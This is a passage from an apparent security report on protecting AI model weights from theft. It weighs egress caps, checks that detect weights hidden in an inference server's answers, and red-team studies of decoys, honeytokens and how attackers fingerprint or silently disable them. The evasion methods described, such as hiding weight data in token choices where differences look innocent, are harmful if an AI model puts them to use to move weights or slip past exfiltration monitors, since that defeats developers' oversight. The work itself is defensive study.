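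RAND's examples aren't fully consistent, so a developer has to do its own calculation. For the capped environment, RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights a year and giving each researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 could take 600 GB a year, or 60 percent of a 1 TB model. The SL5 cap also looks looser than the SL4 one, since it allows twelve times as much data for a model of this size. But the SL5 cap covers every way out of the isolated network, including printed documents and disks, and several people have to review and approve whatever leaves.

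A cap has two other advantages over a decoy. It works just as well when the attacker knows about it, and the developer can test it directly. At SL4, RAND recommends running software inside the protected area that continually tries to copy itself out and contact an outside address. If the software succeeds, the limit has a hole. A decoy is harder to test because the result depends on what a particular attacker notices and believes.

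Egress limits depend on models being much larger than the data that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues write that developers will need other controls if that changes, and RAND makes a similar point about small models with dangerous abilities. They also do little to protect research ideas, because even a visible screen can reveal them, as RAND notes in its later work on algorithmic insights.

### Anthropic's egress controls

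When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls on the computing environments that hold its model weights. It described many of its other new controls as established practice elsewhere, but called the egress controls more unusual and experimental.

Anthropic gave several reasons for limiting egress bandwidth. To set the limits, its engineers had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also helped the people who detect and respond to intrusions. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until an intruder would find it very difficult to take the model weights out undetected, even after compromising many other systems. Security systems could detect the unusual bandwidth use and block the traffic. The company also saw the controls as preparation for moving its weights to networks with no outside connection,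 if that became necessary.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress controls first among ten notable protections for its weights and no longer called them preliminary. It made the modest claim that they make large-scale theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". Neither this report nor Anthropic's earlier account gives the size of the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether a thief would need days or years.

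In the May 2025 document, Anthropic explained its egress controls at length but gave honeypots a single sentence, which said they help identify threats proactively. The difference could reflect novelty as much as priorities, since egress limits for model weights are newer than honeypots.

### The dispute over rate limits

RAND's experts debated rate limits heatedly. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that needn't interfere with legitimate work. Others said they are ineffective and would severely harm that work. RAND doesn't say which systems each side had in mind, and both may have been right about different systems.

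How much an egress limit hinders research depends on what people need to take out. At 400 KB an hour, a researcher can extract about 130 pages of plain text or one fairly small image. This is plenty for reading test results, but someone who studies large recordings of a model's internal activity would have to analyze them inside the protected environment. The limit is a bigger problem for training a model across several sites. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues confines each enclave for the weights to a single facility and requires transfers above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. They concede that this may make multi-site training infeasible. One speculative workaround is to carry the updates between sites once a day.

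Servers that answer customers are the harder problem, because they have to send data out to be useful. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that traffic in and out of providers' data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. RAND's SL4 example allows a 1 TB model about 137 megabytes a day, or some 45,000 pages of text. A data centre sending out 200 GB a day would use up that allowance in about a minute. Developers can reduce the traffic somewhat, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. But a busy service will still send out far more than a tight cap allows, and an intruder who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

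Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a model's answers for hidden data. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A trusted second server with the same prompt and seed can work out which token should have come next. If the real answers keep differing from the expected ones, someone may be altering them to carry hidden data. Chips can also cause differences by rounding numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and a careful thief can hide data among these. In a test on an open model with 30 billion parameters, hidden data could make up less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Stealing a 100 GB copy would take only about 20 days.

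Someone stealing a model's weights slowly may leave too little evidence in any one answer, so a detector has to combine evidence from many. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a test that does this. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 percent, as long as normal traffic stays like the traffic used to set it up. In simulated series of 250 answers on four models, the test raised no false alarms and caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

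Attackers who knew the seed did better, because they could alter only the tokens where an innocent difference was most likely. On one model, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues never caught them, even when they hid about 0.03 bits in each token. At that rate, stealing a 100 GB copy of the weights would take roughly 27 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000. Checks like this can make bulk theft very slow, but they don't protect small secrets. A developer that relies on such checks also needs to keep its decryption keys in sealed hardware, where a compromised server can't read them.

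The sceptics of 2024 therefore had a good point about customer-facing servers, and the newer work answers part of it. But the tests used models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the results varied with the model and the serving software. For weights in storage and most research on them, the objection is mainly about cost, because a hardware cap clearly slows the thief down.

### If prevention cannot be assumed

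Some experts told RAND that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, hardening will not reliably keep the weights from a leading state that makes them a top priority. But decoys would hardly do better, since an attacker who can defeat eight independent layers can probably avoid a fake server too. Hardening is still worthwhile against everyone else, and Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable.

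A developer that expects some break-ins to succeed should favour controls that keep working afterwards. Patching a laptop doesn't help once the intruder has found another way in, but a hardware cap on outgoing data still limits what he can take. The tighter the cap a developer can tolerate, the less detection it needs. At 400 KB an hour, stealing the model would take longer than the model stays useful, even if nobody noticed the theft. Thiergart and colleagues aim for this kind of safety, with a physical limit that holds when detection fails. At 50 GB a month, a thief who goes unnoticed for two months may have what he wants, so the cap is valuable mainly because it gives the developer time to act on a warning.

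Prevention can fail for weeks without the developer knowing, as it did when contractors got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of an outside tip and closed the route the same day. Its engineers could fix the flaw quickly but hadn't known about it. More money for hardening might have prevented this flaw, or might have been spent on a different one. A decoy might not have helped either, because the contractors were using a working key on a real model.

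Even a developer that puts prevention first needs some way to notice intruders, and a few tripwires can be part of this. They belong mainly on the ordinary company network, where intruders look for credentials and a path to the protected servers, and where a tight cap on outgoing data would stop people from working. But the developer should add them only after removing stray copies, restricting the interfaces, requiring second approvals and setting a first limit on outgoing data. The case for a staffed deception programme is weaker, because it would need engineers who could instead adapt research tools to the restricted interfaces or separate the security layers.

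## Experiments with attackers who know that decoys are present

A developer has to assume that state attackers expect decoys, because Anthropic announced in 2024 that it planned to use fake model weights, and RAND has publicly advised installing honeypots. Decoys that fool only attackers who don't expect them would do little against the attackers who worry developers most.

Researchers have tested whether decoys work on attackers who know they are present. The attackers were red teams, professionals who attack a client's network to find its weaknesses. Three of the main experiments share an author, Kimberly Ferguson-Walter of the US National Security Agency, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be.

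### One red team, four attacks

The earliest experiment followed a three-person red team that attacked a live research network four times, about six months apart, with orders to map it and take anything of interest. The members explained their thinking aloud as they worked. The decoys were simple and low-interaction. *Friend or Faux* (Ferguson-Walter, LaFon and Shade, 2017) first described the experiment, and *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) summarised all four phases.

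In the first phase the team knew nothing about the decoys, which made up 19 percent of the machines but drew 83 percent of the exploits. An average decoy therefore attracted about 21 times as many exploits as an average real machine. The team went for the machines that looked most vulnerable, which at the time meant those running Windows XP. Repeated attempts probably raised the figure too, since people often retry an exploit that fails. The failures troubled the team, but members blamed their typing or their tools rather than the machines.

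Before the second phase, the researchers told the team that the network contained decoys and that it had been fooled by them in the first phase. The team became more cautious and switched from targeting Windows XP machines to targeting Windows 7 machines. This didn't help, because both groups of machines included decoys as well as real machines.

In the third phase, the researchers told the attacking team that the network contained decoys when it did not. The team spent a lot of time looking for them, confidently labelled some real machines as decoys, and never worked out that there were none.

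For the fourth phase, the team got the decoy product's user guide and marketing material in advance. They still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected, but they avoided detection because they had learned from the guide what would trigger an alert. To do so, they had to use slower, older methods and stop sending packets over the network. They presumably relied on the data and network traffic they could observe on machines they already controlled.

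The fourth phase shows that an attacker can beat a decoy without recognising it if he knows which actions set it off and avoids those actions everywhere.

The case study is weak as an experiment. It had three participants and no control group, and the team had more practice at each attack than at the one before. Ferguson-Walter and her colleagues designed a much larger study to fix these problems.

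### The Tularosa study

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which more than 130 professional red teamers each worked alone on a copy of the same simulated company network. They played a state-style hacking group that already had a foothold and wanted to learn as much as possible about valuable targets. The network had 50 real machines, and the researchers added 50 decoys for half of the participants. The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attempt to break into one failed.

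The researchers also added one sentence to some participants' instructions: "There may be deception on the network." This produced four groups, with decoys present or absent and participants informed or not. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the first day's results for 123 people.

| Result | No decoys, not informed (control) | No decoys, informed | Decoys, not informed | Decoys, informed |
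| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful exploits reported, average per person | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| People who copied out valuable files | 9 of 35 | 4 of 28 | 4 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Minutes until the first decoy alert | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Decoy alerts of all kinds, average per person | – | – | 12,090 | 19,668 |
| People who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

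Decoys clearly hindered the attackers. With decoys present, participants reported far fewer successful exploits and aimed commands at an average of about 23 real machines, compared with 32 without decoys. Fewer participants copied out valuable files, the outcome most similar to stealing model weights, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The two most quoted findings depend on the number of decoys. Where decoys were present, 52 percent of the commands that included a machine's address were aimed at a decoy. Half of the machines were decoys, so choosing at random would have produced almost the same figure. The participants couldn't tell the decoys from the real machines, but they weren't especially drawn to the decoys either, unlike the team in the case study.

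Every participant on a network with decoys also set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. When half the machines are fake, someone who contacts only five at random will touch a decoy 97 percent of the time, and an ordinary scan of the network touches every machine. An AI developer that hides a dozen decoys among thousands of machines shouldn't expect the same result against an intruder who doesn't scan.

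Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys have the greatest effect when attackers know that deception is in use, which contradicts the common view that decoys have to stay secret. However, several of the comparisons behind this conclusion are between the informed group with decoys and the control group, which had neither decoys nor a warning. Isolating the effect of the warning requires comparing the two groups that faced decoys. Informed participants reported slightly fewer successful exploits than uninformed ones (1.9 against 2.3), and two informed participants took valuable files, compared with four uninformed ones. These differences are too small to show that the warning made decoys more effective at stopping people, but they don't suggest that it made them less effective.

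The warning didn't help people recognise decoys. Only one participant correctly identified any, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. According to Ferguson-Walter, informed participants on networks with decoys misidentified 45 percent more machines than uninformed participants did.

Falsely warning attackers about decoys had less effect than the case study suggests. Some participants who had no decoys on their network blamed deception for a wasted day, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect on the group's performance. They suspect that the simulated network had too few oddities that a nervous intruder might mistake for traps. Until someone shows that such bluffs work, a developer shouldn't rely on them.

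### Which alarms a warning weakens

The warning hardly changed how far participants got, but it changed which alerts they set off. Informed participants triggered their first decoy alert about nine minutes sooner and set off more alerts overall. The extra alerts came from light contact, such as scans. Only half as many informed participants as uninformed ones tried to log in to a decoy.

The researchers think that informed participants went looking for the deception, and one participant reported wasting a lot of time on this. Consistent with that account, informed participants selected about twice as many decoys as real targets in their main attack tool, 3.4 on average against 1.7. But they seem to have given up on each decoy sooner. For one popular Windows exploit, the uninformed group with decoys saw 3,015 failure messages and the informed group saw 1,098. That difference wasn't statistically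 significant, but it suggests that a warning stops people from repeatedly trying to break into decoys.

How much an AI developer loses when attackers know about its decoys therefore depends on what the decoys detect. A decoy that reports any contact caught informed people sooner than uninformed people, at least when they felt free to scan. Fake login pages and fake cloud keys raise an alert only when someone tries to log in or use the key, which informed attackers are less likely to do.

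Informed participants with decoys were also less likely to try using stolen credentials. The researchers had used an administrator account to set up the real machines, and participants who broke into one could find the account's credentials and use them to go further. In the control group, 53 percent tried this, compared with 25 percent of informed participants with decoys. The paper gives the probability of such a gap arising by chance as about 0.003, but the test statistic it reports corresponds to about 0.03, which is still significant but weaker evidence.

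Major, Souza and colleagues (2021), in *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data*, take this as a sign that attackers who know about deception may restrain themselves. That is plausible, but some participants may never have got far enough to find the account. If restraint does explain part of the gap, it both hurts and helps the defender. An intruder who distrusts every password he finds is less likely to use a honeytoken, but he also gives up one of the quickest ways to reach valuable machines.

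### Slowing attackers who have no warning

*The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) measured delay more directly, on people who didn't know that deception was involved. The participants, 59 employees of a technology company, took a short course in attack techniques and then had two and a half hours to steal a file from a small network. For about half of them, software interfered with their commands. It listed two machines that didn't exist, replaced a program they had copied, ran a scheduled task five minutes late and corrupted the file they were trying to take.

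Significantly fewer people in the deceived group completed the task. Those who did took 106 minutes on average, compared with 76 in the control group, even after the researchers subtracted the built-in five-minute delay. The deceived participants spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to the fake machines as to the ones that responded. Seven more sent a file out without completing the task, and may have left thinking they had succeeded. Only 41 percent of the deceived group said afterwards that they thought the system had tried to deceive them.

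About 73 percent of the participants had no red-team experience, and only 63 percent of the control group completed the task. Participants also could not use tools that would have bypassed the deception, but skilled attackers would bring such tools. A thief who knew that a developer might corrupt outgoing files could test a sample of the weights before relying on the rest. Shade and colleagues therefore show that deception can slow people down, but they do not show that it slows skilled attackers who expect it.

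### Warned attackers who pay for mistakes

Attackers in Tularosa lost only time when they attacked a decoy. The HackIT experiment added a penalty. For *Decoys in Cybersecurity*, Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021) recruited 48 people who had passed a quiz on security basics and gave them an hour in a simulation with 40 machines, half of them honeypots. They warned participants in the instructions that the defenders might use deception. Participants who broke into a honeypot and took its file lost as many points as they would have gained by doing the same to a real machine.

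One group faced honeypots with typical default settings, another faced honeypots disguised as real machines, and a third faced both disguised honeypots and real machines made to look like honeypots. The second and third groups aimed a larger share of their attacks at honeypots than the first. At first sight, a good disguise works even on people who have been warned and stand to lose by being fooled.

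The game's rules offer a simpler explanation. An exploit always worked on a default honeypot but only 40 percent of the time on a disguised one, so disguised honeypots took more attempts to break into. Even if the disguises fooled nobody, people who chose machines at random and kept trying until they got in would aim about 29 percent of their attempts at honeypots in the default group, 50 percent when only the honeypots were disguised, and 67 percent when the real machines were disguised as well.

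Neither the share of successful attacks that hit honeypots nor the participants' final scores differed significantly between the groups, which also supports this reading. Because everyone received the warning, the experiment can't show what difference the warning made.

A questionnaire gives slightly better evidence that decoys can distract people who are looking for them. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) showed 47 people file listings and web traffic, and asked them to mark what they would attack and what they thought was a trap. Adding decoys made participants about 22 percent less likely, on average, to find a real weakness. But marking a line takes a few seconds, whereas a real intruder can investigate before acting.

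### Exploiting attackers' biases

Researchers have more recently tried to influence attackers' judgement as well as hide traps from them. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funds ReSCIND, a programme that aims to impede attackers by exploiting common errors in human thinking. One of its projects, GAMBiT, produced the largest recent experiment. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 61 skilled participants two days to break into a simulated business network of 38 machines and steal data. The sessions ran between July 2024 and March 2025.

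For 41 of the participants, the researchers planted "cognitive triggers". These included accounts that looked like administrators' but had no special rights, and a note with credentials that offered a quick but risky alternative to a slower attack. The researchers expected participants to use the credentials because of loss aversion, in this case a dislike of losing time.

The triggers diverted people. In the main comparison, participants without triggers aimed 67.8 percent of their commands at the 13 machines that led to the goal, compared with 49.5 percent for participants with triggers. People with triggers also set off more intrusion alerts on one machine the researchers examined closely. The evidence that triggers stopped people from getting deeper into the network is weaker, because the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0495) and most participants never got past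 the second of 12 stages.

Individual triggers had mixed effects. The fake administrator accounts caused no clear change in how people used such accounts, and a password-protected decoy was associated with fewer alerts. Loss aversion is also an uncertain basis for a defence. The note meant to trigger it had one of the strongest effects in GAMBiT, but *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) found that loss aversion had no notable effect on whether 17 hacking-contest players persisted with a task.

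Beltz and colleagues argue that triggers work below conscious awareness, so attackers should find them harder to avoid than honeypots. But they didn't test the triggers on people who knew about them, and someone who suspects that a note is bait can avoid using the credentials in it. Another paper on the project, *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), reports that participants' answers to psychological questionnaires were statistically linked to their attacking skill. The best attackers may therefore think differently from average ones, and a trigger that works on most testers could fail on the best.

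### How hired testers differ from intelligence officers

Several features of these experiments probably make decoys look more effective than they would be against a patient state attacker. Participants in Tularosa had one day on each network, while more than half of them normally spent a week or longer on a job. Time pressure makes people scan quickly and take risks. The participants also faced no live defenders and no penalty for conspicuous activity. A real operator who triggers an alarm could lose access that took his intelligence service years to build, so he has far more reason to go slowly.

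The decoys also doubled the size of the network, so part of the delay came from the extra machines to search. Ferguson-Walter points out that decoys slow attackers this way in practice too. That is true of a large decoy system, but a handful of tripwires would hardly lengthen the search.

Tularosa may make decoys look less effective than they can be, because its own were very basic. More elaborate ones might have held people's attention for longer. But its participants worked alone with standard tools, although most were used to working in teams. A state could assign specialists to study anything suspicious and write its own software.

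Nobody knows how far the psychological results apply to foreign intelligence services. All the Tularosa participants were American red teamers. They scored higher than the general population on agreeableness, which includes a tendency to trust. AI agents may also respond differently from these human participants.

### An attacker who has read the manual

An OC5 attacker has a state's budget and years to prepare, so he can buy the same deception product as the developer, run it in a laboratory and find out exactly what triggers its alarms. He may also bribe an employee or break into the vendor to learn how the developer has configured it. An attacker learns very little from Tularosa's one-sentence warning by comparison.

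The user-guide phase of the case study is the closest to an OC5 attack, so it is the most important result for this question despite its small size. The team had already practised on the network, which is a flaw in the experiment but also makes it more realistic, since a state may return to the same target for years. Three people avoided every alarm after reading a manual, so a developer has to assume that a state can too. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also expect decoys to work less well once attackers know the product, its location and its settings, and they think some state groups will learn to avoid decoys. Technical tests that distinguish decoys from real machines would help such groups further.

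A developer can make this harder by keeping the details secret and building some tripwires itself, so that attackers can't buy a manual for them. It can also repeat the fourth phase on its own network by giving a red team the full documentation of its decoys, allowing it several weeks and ending the exercise at the first alert. A security chief would learn more about OC5 from that test than from another one-day trial with people who know nothing about the decoys.

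Decoys are more likely to delay an OC5 attacker than to detect one. The team in the fourth phase escaped detection only by giving up fast methods, and a state that avoids the same alarms has to accept similar limits for as long as it stays in the network. Nobody measured how much time the team lost. In Tularosa, informed participants took an average of 175 minutes to target their first real machine and uninformed participants took 129, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. An extra 46 minutes wouldn't matter to an intelligence service that has a year, but having to avoid the network for months might matter a great deal.

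A thief who is slowed but not noticed still gets the weights, so delay helps only if it gives other defences more time to find him. As an invented example, suppose ordinary monitoring has a 0.5 percent chance each day of catching an intruder who needs 60 days. It will catch him 26 percent of the time. If fear of decoys stretches the operation to 120 days, the figure rises to 45 percent. But the same fear also makes him quieter. If his caution halves the daily chance of catching him, the total falls back to 26 percent and the developer has gained only time. A developer therefore can't assume that a slower attacker is easier to catch.

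The case study and Tularosa both used cheap, low-interaction decoys. These frustrated professionals who had only a general warning, which supports buying a few tripwires against attackers below OC5. None of these experiments tested whether a staffed programme with high-interaction decoys can hold the attention of a skilled intruder who expects them. Ferguson-Walter, who strongly favours deception, writes that the balance of effort and reward for such systems is still unknown.

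## What happens when attackers can test for decoys

In the red-team case study, three people avoided a decoy product's alarms after reading its manual, although they still found the decoys hard to pick out. An attacker who can tell which objects are fake does even better, because he can ignore them and work normally everywhere else. Security researchers call the technical checks for this "fingerprinting". *Honeysweeper* (Msaad, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2023) defines fingerprinting of honeytokens as detecting their presence without triggering an alert. Avoiding the alert matters because it would warn the defender.

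Fingerprinting works because decoys are incomplete imitations. *WiP* (Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues, 2024), a paper on combining several kinds of deception, lists the usual faults. A honeypot may run on its default settings, support only some of a real machine's commands, or give the same answer every time. Honeytokens made from one template resemble each other.

### How often attackers could recognise decoys

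Attackers have tested for decoys for more than twenty years. In 2004 Neal Krawetz described a commercial tool that helped bulk email senders avoid honeypots. In 2018 Vetterl and Clayton identified 7,605 honeypots across the internet, using a single packet for each. According to *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), those honeypots ran nine different programs, and their owners had not updated 27 percent of them in the previous 31 months. Their detection was therefore partly due to neglect, which a company can fix.

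Honeytokens have done little better. Msaad and colleagues studied Canarytokens, a popular open-source service that offered 20 types of honeytoken. They read its code and examined tokens it generated, and could identify 14 of the 20 types without raising an alert. The count gives every type equal weight, so it doesn't measure how many of the tokens in use an attacker would spot. But it does show the risk of relying on a public generator, since anyone can study its code.

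The newest measurement shows how much published knowledge helps attackers detect decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues built an AI program that attacks networks and gave one version an explanation of known honeypot fingerprints. That version correctly identified 97 percent of the honeypots, while the version without the explanation identified 19 percent. The informed version mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7 percent of the time. Both versions encountered nearly the same clues, so the difference lay in how they interpreted them. The honeypots were well-known open-source programs, so the result is a poor guide to how easily attackers could detect a decoy that a developer builds itself and never publishes.

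An attacker who recognizes a decoy can also try to disable it without being noticed. Cordeiro and colleagues found a way to stop one honeypot from responding while basic checks still showed it as reachable and its own log recorded nothing. To the security team, a decoy in that state looks the same as one that nobody has touched. A developer that buys decoys should therefore test them periodically by setting them off.

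### When it pays an intruder to test

Decoys can influence an attacker who never touches one. The economist Joshua Gans argued in an August 2026 newsletter that honeytokens "may punch well above their weight" because attackers are more cautious when honeytokens might be present. He was writing about AI agents, but the reasoning applies to human intruders too. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which quotes him, models a honeytoken as an increase in the attacker's perceived risk of detection.

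A game with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be and how an easy test undermines it. An intruder finds a key and knows what share *f* of such keys are fake. He gains 100 from using a real key and loses 300 from using a fake one, because the alarm may end his operation. If he uses the key without testing it, his average gain is 100(1 − *f*) − 300*f*, or 100 − 400*f*, which is positive as long as fewer than 25 percent of the keys are fake. Above that share he leaves the keys alone, so the decoys protect the real keys even if no one uses a decoy.

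Suppose the intruder can now run a perfect, silent test that lowers his payoff by 30 each time. He uses only the real keys, so he expects 100(1 − *f*) − 30, or 70 − 100*f*, where *f* is the share of fakes. Testing beats using keys blindly when the expected loss from fakes, 300*f*, exceeds 30, which means more than 10 percent are fake. It beats giving up as long as fewer than 70 percent are fake. A defender who wants alarms must therefore keep the fakes at or below 10 percent, while one who wants to scare the intruder off needs more than 70 percent, or more than two fakes for every real key.

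The table shows what happens if 100 such intruders each find one key.

| Share of fake keys | No test available: alerts | No test available: real keys used | Test available: alerts | Test available: real keys used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 | 95 | 5 | 95 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When 20 percent of the keys are fake, intruders who gain a way to test for fakes stop setting off alerts, but no real keys are protected. At 30 percent, the security team sees no alerts whether or not intruders have a test, but intruders without one give up, while those with one use the 70 real keys. Fewer triggered decoys therefore need not mean fewer attacks on real assets, and a year without alerts is weak evidence that decoys deter anyone.

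Whether the intruder should test depends heavily on how many fakes the test misses. If it misses three in ten, he tests only when between about 14 and 37 percent of the keys are fake, and gives up above that. If it misses more than 60 percent, it is never worth 30 to him. A test that found only 19 percent of fakes, like the uninformed program in the experiment by Cordeiro and colleagues, would be worthless at these stakes, while one as accurate as their informed program would be almost as good as a perfect test. The defender therefore needs decoys that attackers miss often enough to make testing not worthwhile, even if they recognise some of them.

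The game assumes that the intruder knows the share of fakes, which he usually won't. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* similarly treats the perceived risk of detection as a known constant, but warns that uncertainty about whether tripwires exist doesn't in general have the same effect as the average risk. For example, if exactly 10 percent of keys are fake, an intruder who uses ten of them has a 65 percent chance of touching a decoy. If instead there is a one-in-five chance that half the keys are fake and otherwise none are, the average share is still 10 percent, but his chance of touching a decoy falls to 20 percent, so rumours of decoys can't fully replace installing them.

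### What a leading state can do

A leading state has more at stake in each attempt. If the gains and losses in the game are a hundred times larger and the test still costs 30, the intruder tests whenever more than 0.1 percent of the keys are fake, and gives up only when more than 99.7 percent are. Adjusting the share of decoys achieves little against such an attacker, so the developer has to make the tests fail or make them noisy.

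Studying commercial decoy products in advance also makes each test less work for the state, because its operators can use what they learn at many companies. If a developer builds its own decoys, the operators have to study them on the developer's network, where someone might notice, but building them takes more of the developer's engineering time.

An attacker who recruits an insider with the decoy plan doesn't need technical tests to find the decoys. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) models this extreme case in a study of Active Directory, the system many companies use to manage Windows accounts and permissions. Its "simple" attacker can't distinguish honeypots from real machines, so each honeypot on a short route to the most powerful account has some chance of catching him. Its "competent" attacker recognises every honeypot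 and avoids it. The defender can stop him only by placing honeypots so that every route from his entry point to that account passes through at least one.

In that extreme case, the decoys have to act as a barrier. A developer able to put a decoy on every remaining route to the weights could usually close those routes instead, which would also stop an attacker willing to set off the alarm. If an insider may have leaked the plan, the next engineer is more useful working on access control than on deception.

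An intruder can also test for decoys silently by watching the network long enough to see which keys employees use and which servers the training jobs contact. He can then treat everything else as suspect. Watching takes time, during which other defences may detect him. If the chance of discovery is 0.5 percent a day, the invented figure used earlier, a month of watching adds a 14 percent risk. A careful state might accept that, especially if it can watch from a machine that the developer monitors poorly.

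### Whether a fake weights file survives inspection

A thief can test a file of fake weights, such as the one in RAND's honeypot example, more thoroughly than a fake key, because the thief can load the file and run it. How much this matters depends on what the developer is using the file for.

A decoy file used as a tripwire only has to look real from the outside. If the storage server raises an alert whenever anyone reads the file, a thief who opens it to inspect the numbers has already triggered the alert. Before opening it, he could still be suspicious of its name, size, age or location, or notice that no training job ever uses it. The developer can easily get the name and size right, but a history of use is harder to fake. An engineer could write a script that reads the file every night, though exempting the script from the alarm would create the same blind spot as exempting a vulnerability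 scanner.

Where the alarm is placed also matters. Landsborough and colleagues point out that some decoy files send an alert only when someone opens them, and may not send one if the thief opens them offline. Someone stealing weights would normally want to run them on his own machines, so an alert built into the file would often come too late or not at all. An alarm on the storage server avoids this problem, unless the thief controls the server or finds an unmonitored backup copy.

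A decoy file wastes the thief's time only if it survives a closer look, and a file of random numbers doesn't. An engineer could instead shuffle the numbers within each layer of an old model, which would keep their overall distribution realistic, but the model wouldn't work. If the decoy were an intact old model, the thief could ask it a few difficult questions and find that it performs far below the developer's current products. A fake that could pass a thorough test would probably be worth stealing itself.

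A fake model may still delay a thief who can't run it before copying it. At RAND's SL5 cap of 50 GB a month, copying a worthless 1 TB file would take 20 months. But a thief would probably check a sample first, and one who has taken over the developer's own processors could run the whole model there, though those are some of the company's most closely monitored machines. The developer can therefore count on delaying the thief only for as long as a convincing check takes, which may be hours instead of months.

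*HoneyRoute* (2026) deals with a decoy model that answers suspicious users in place of the real one. Its operator wants the replies to resemble the real model's and also to carry hidden signals that help trace the attacker. These aims conflict because each added signal makes the replies less like the real model's. The operator can record the session instead, which leaves the replies unchanged but captures only what the attacker chooses to reveal. A decoy model behind an interface is in one respect easier to defend than a fake file, because the operator controls how many questions the attacker can ask, while a thief who has copied a file can test it as often as they like.

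### Making decoys harder to recognise

Defenders can tailor decoys to the organisation. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) presents a generator that fills false credentials with the company's domain, service names and naming conventions. An ordinary template might produce a correctly formatted cloud key for an account called "admin", which would look odd at a company that names every account after a service.

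Weinberg's generator raised "human acceptance" from 6.2 to 100 percent, and cut the average chance that a simulated scanner would flag a token from 39 to 13 percent. No people took part in the test, and human acceptance was a score calculated by a set of rules, mostly from how well the token fitted the organisation. The rules raised a token's score for company-specific words and lowered it for generic ones, and the generator was built to add the former and avoid the latter. The simulated scanners checked for much the same things, and the test covered only 32 tokens per method at four invented organisations. Weinberg lists trials with security professionals and with attackers who tune their tools as future work. Tailoring is sensible and cheap, but these figures don't show that it would fool a skilled intruder.

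Developers can also fit honeytokens to the statistical patterns of real credentials. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) models which characters tend to follow one another in each type of credential, then generates fakes from that model. Random noise added to the model keeps any single real credential from influencing it much, which limits what a decoy can reveal about the secrets it imitates. Chauhan and Revankar designed this method for AI agents that hold credentials and might be tricked into leaking them.

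If an attacker sees *m* real credentials and *k* fakes and picks one at random, the chance that he picks a fake is *k*/(*m* + *k*), or 75 percent with one real key and three fakes. Chauhan and Revankar warn that this protection can collapse if anything else shows which key works, such as a label linking it to a real tool. Giving a fake key realistic characters doesn't help much if the settings file around it reveals that it is fake. In a small set of scenarios, Chauhan and Revankar's detector caught every leaked honeytoken with no false alarms. This shows that the detector recognises its own fakes, but it is little evidence of whether an attacker would.

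Decoys in cloud accounts have the same weakness. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system that investigates intrusions after someone touches a decoy, and acknowledges that an attacker who recognises and avoids the decoy produces no signal. Someone with a valid login can compare a decoy with the real resources around it, for example by how often staff use them. The paper did not test how easily attackers could do this. It recommends using several kinds of decoy, so that an intruder has to avoid all of them, with names that follow the company's own conventions and contents that change faster than an intruder can study them. Frequent changes also make an old copy of the decoy plan less useful, but they create regular work for whoever maintains the decoys.

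Real assets that the company no longer uses solve part of the problem, because nobody has to invent their history. A retired server already has logs, accounts and settings from its former users. An engineer can disconnect it from anything valuable, cancel its credentials and turn on an alarm. An intruder who checks for current use will still notice that the server is idle, and it may have old vulnerabilities that help him attack other machines. Model weights make poor decoys of this kind because a retired model may still be dangerous or valuable, and keeping a spare copy goes against RAND's advice to hold weights in a few central places.

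Keeping the decoy plan from most staff addresses the recruited insider more directly, and RAND recommends this secrecy for honeypots. Nevo calculates that sharing the plan with five employees instead of 50 raises the chance that they are all trustworthy from about 36 to about 90 percent. Employees who don't know the plan will touch more decoys by mistake, causing some false alarms. An engineer who works on the storage system every day may also work out which files are fake without seeing any plan.

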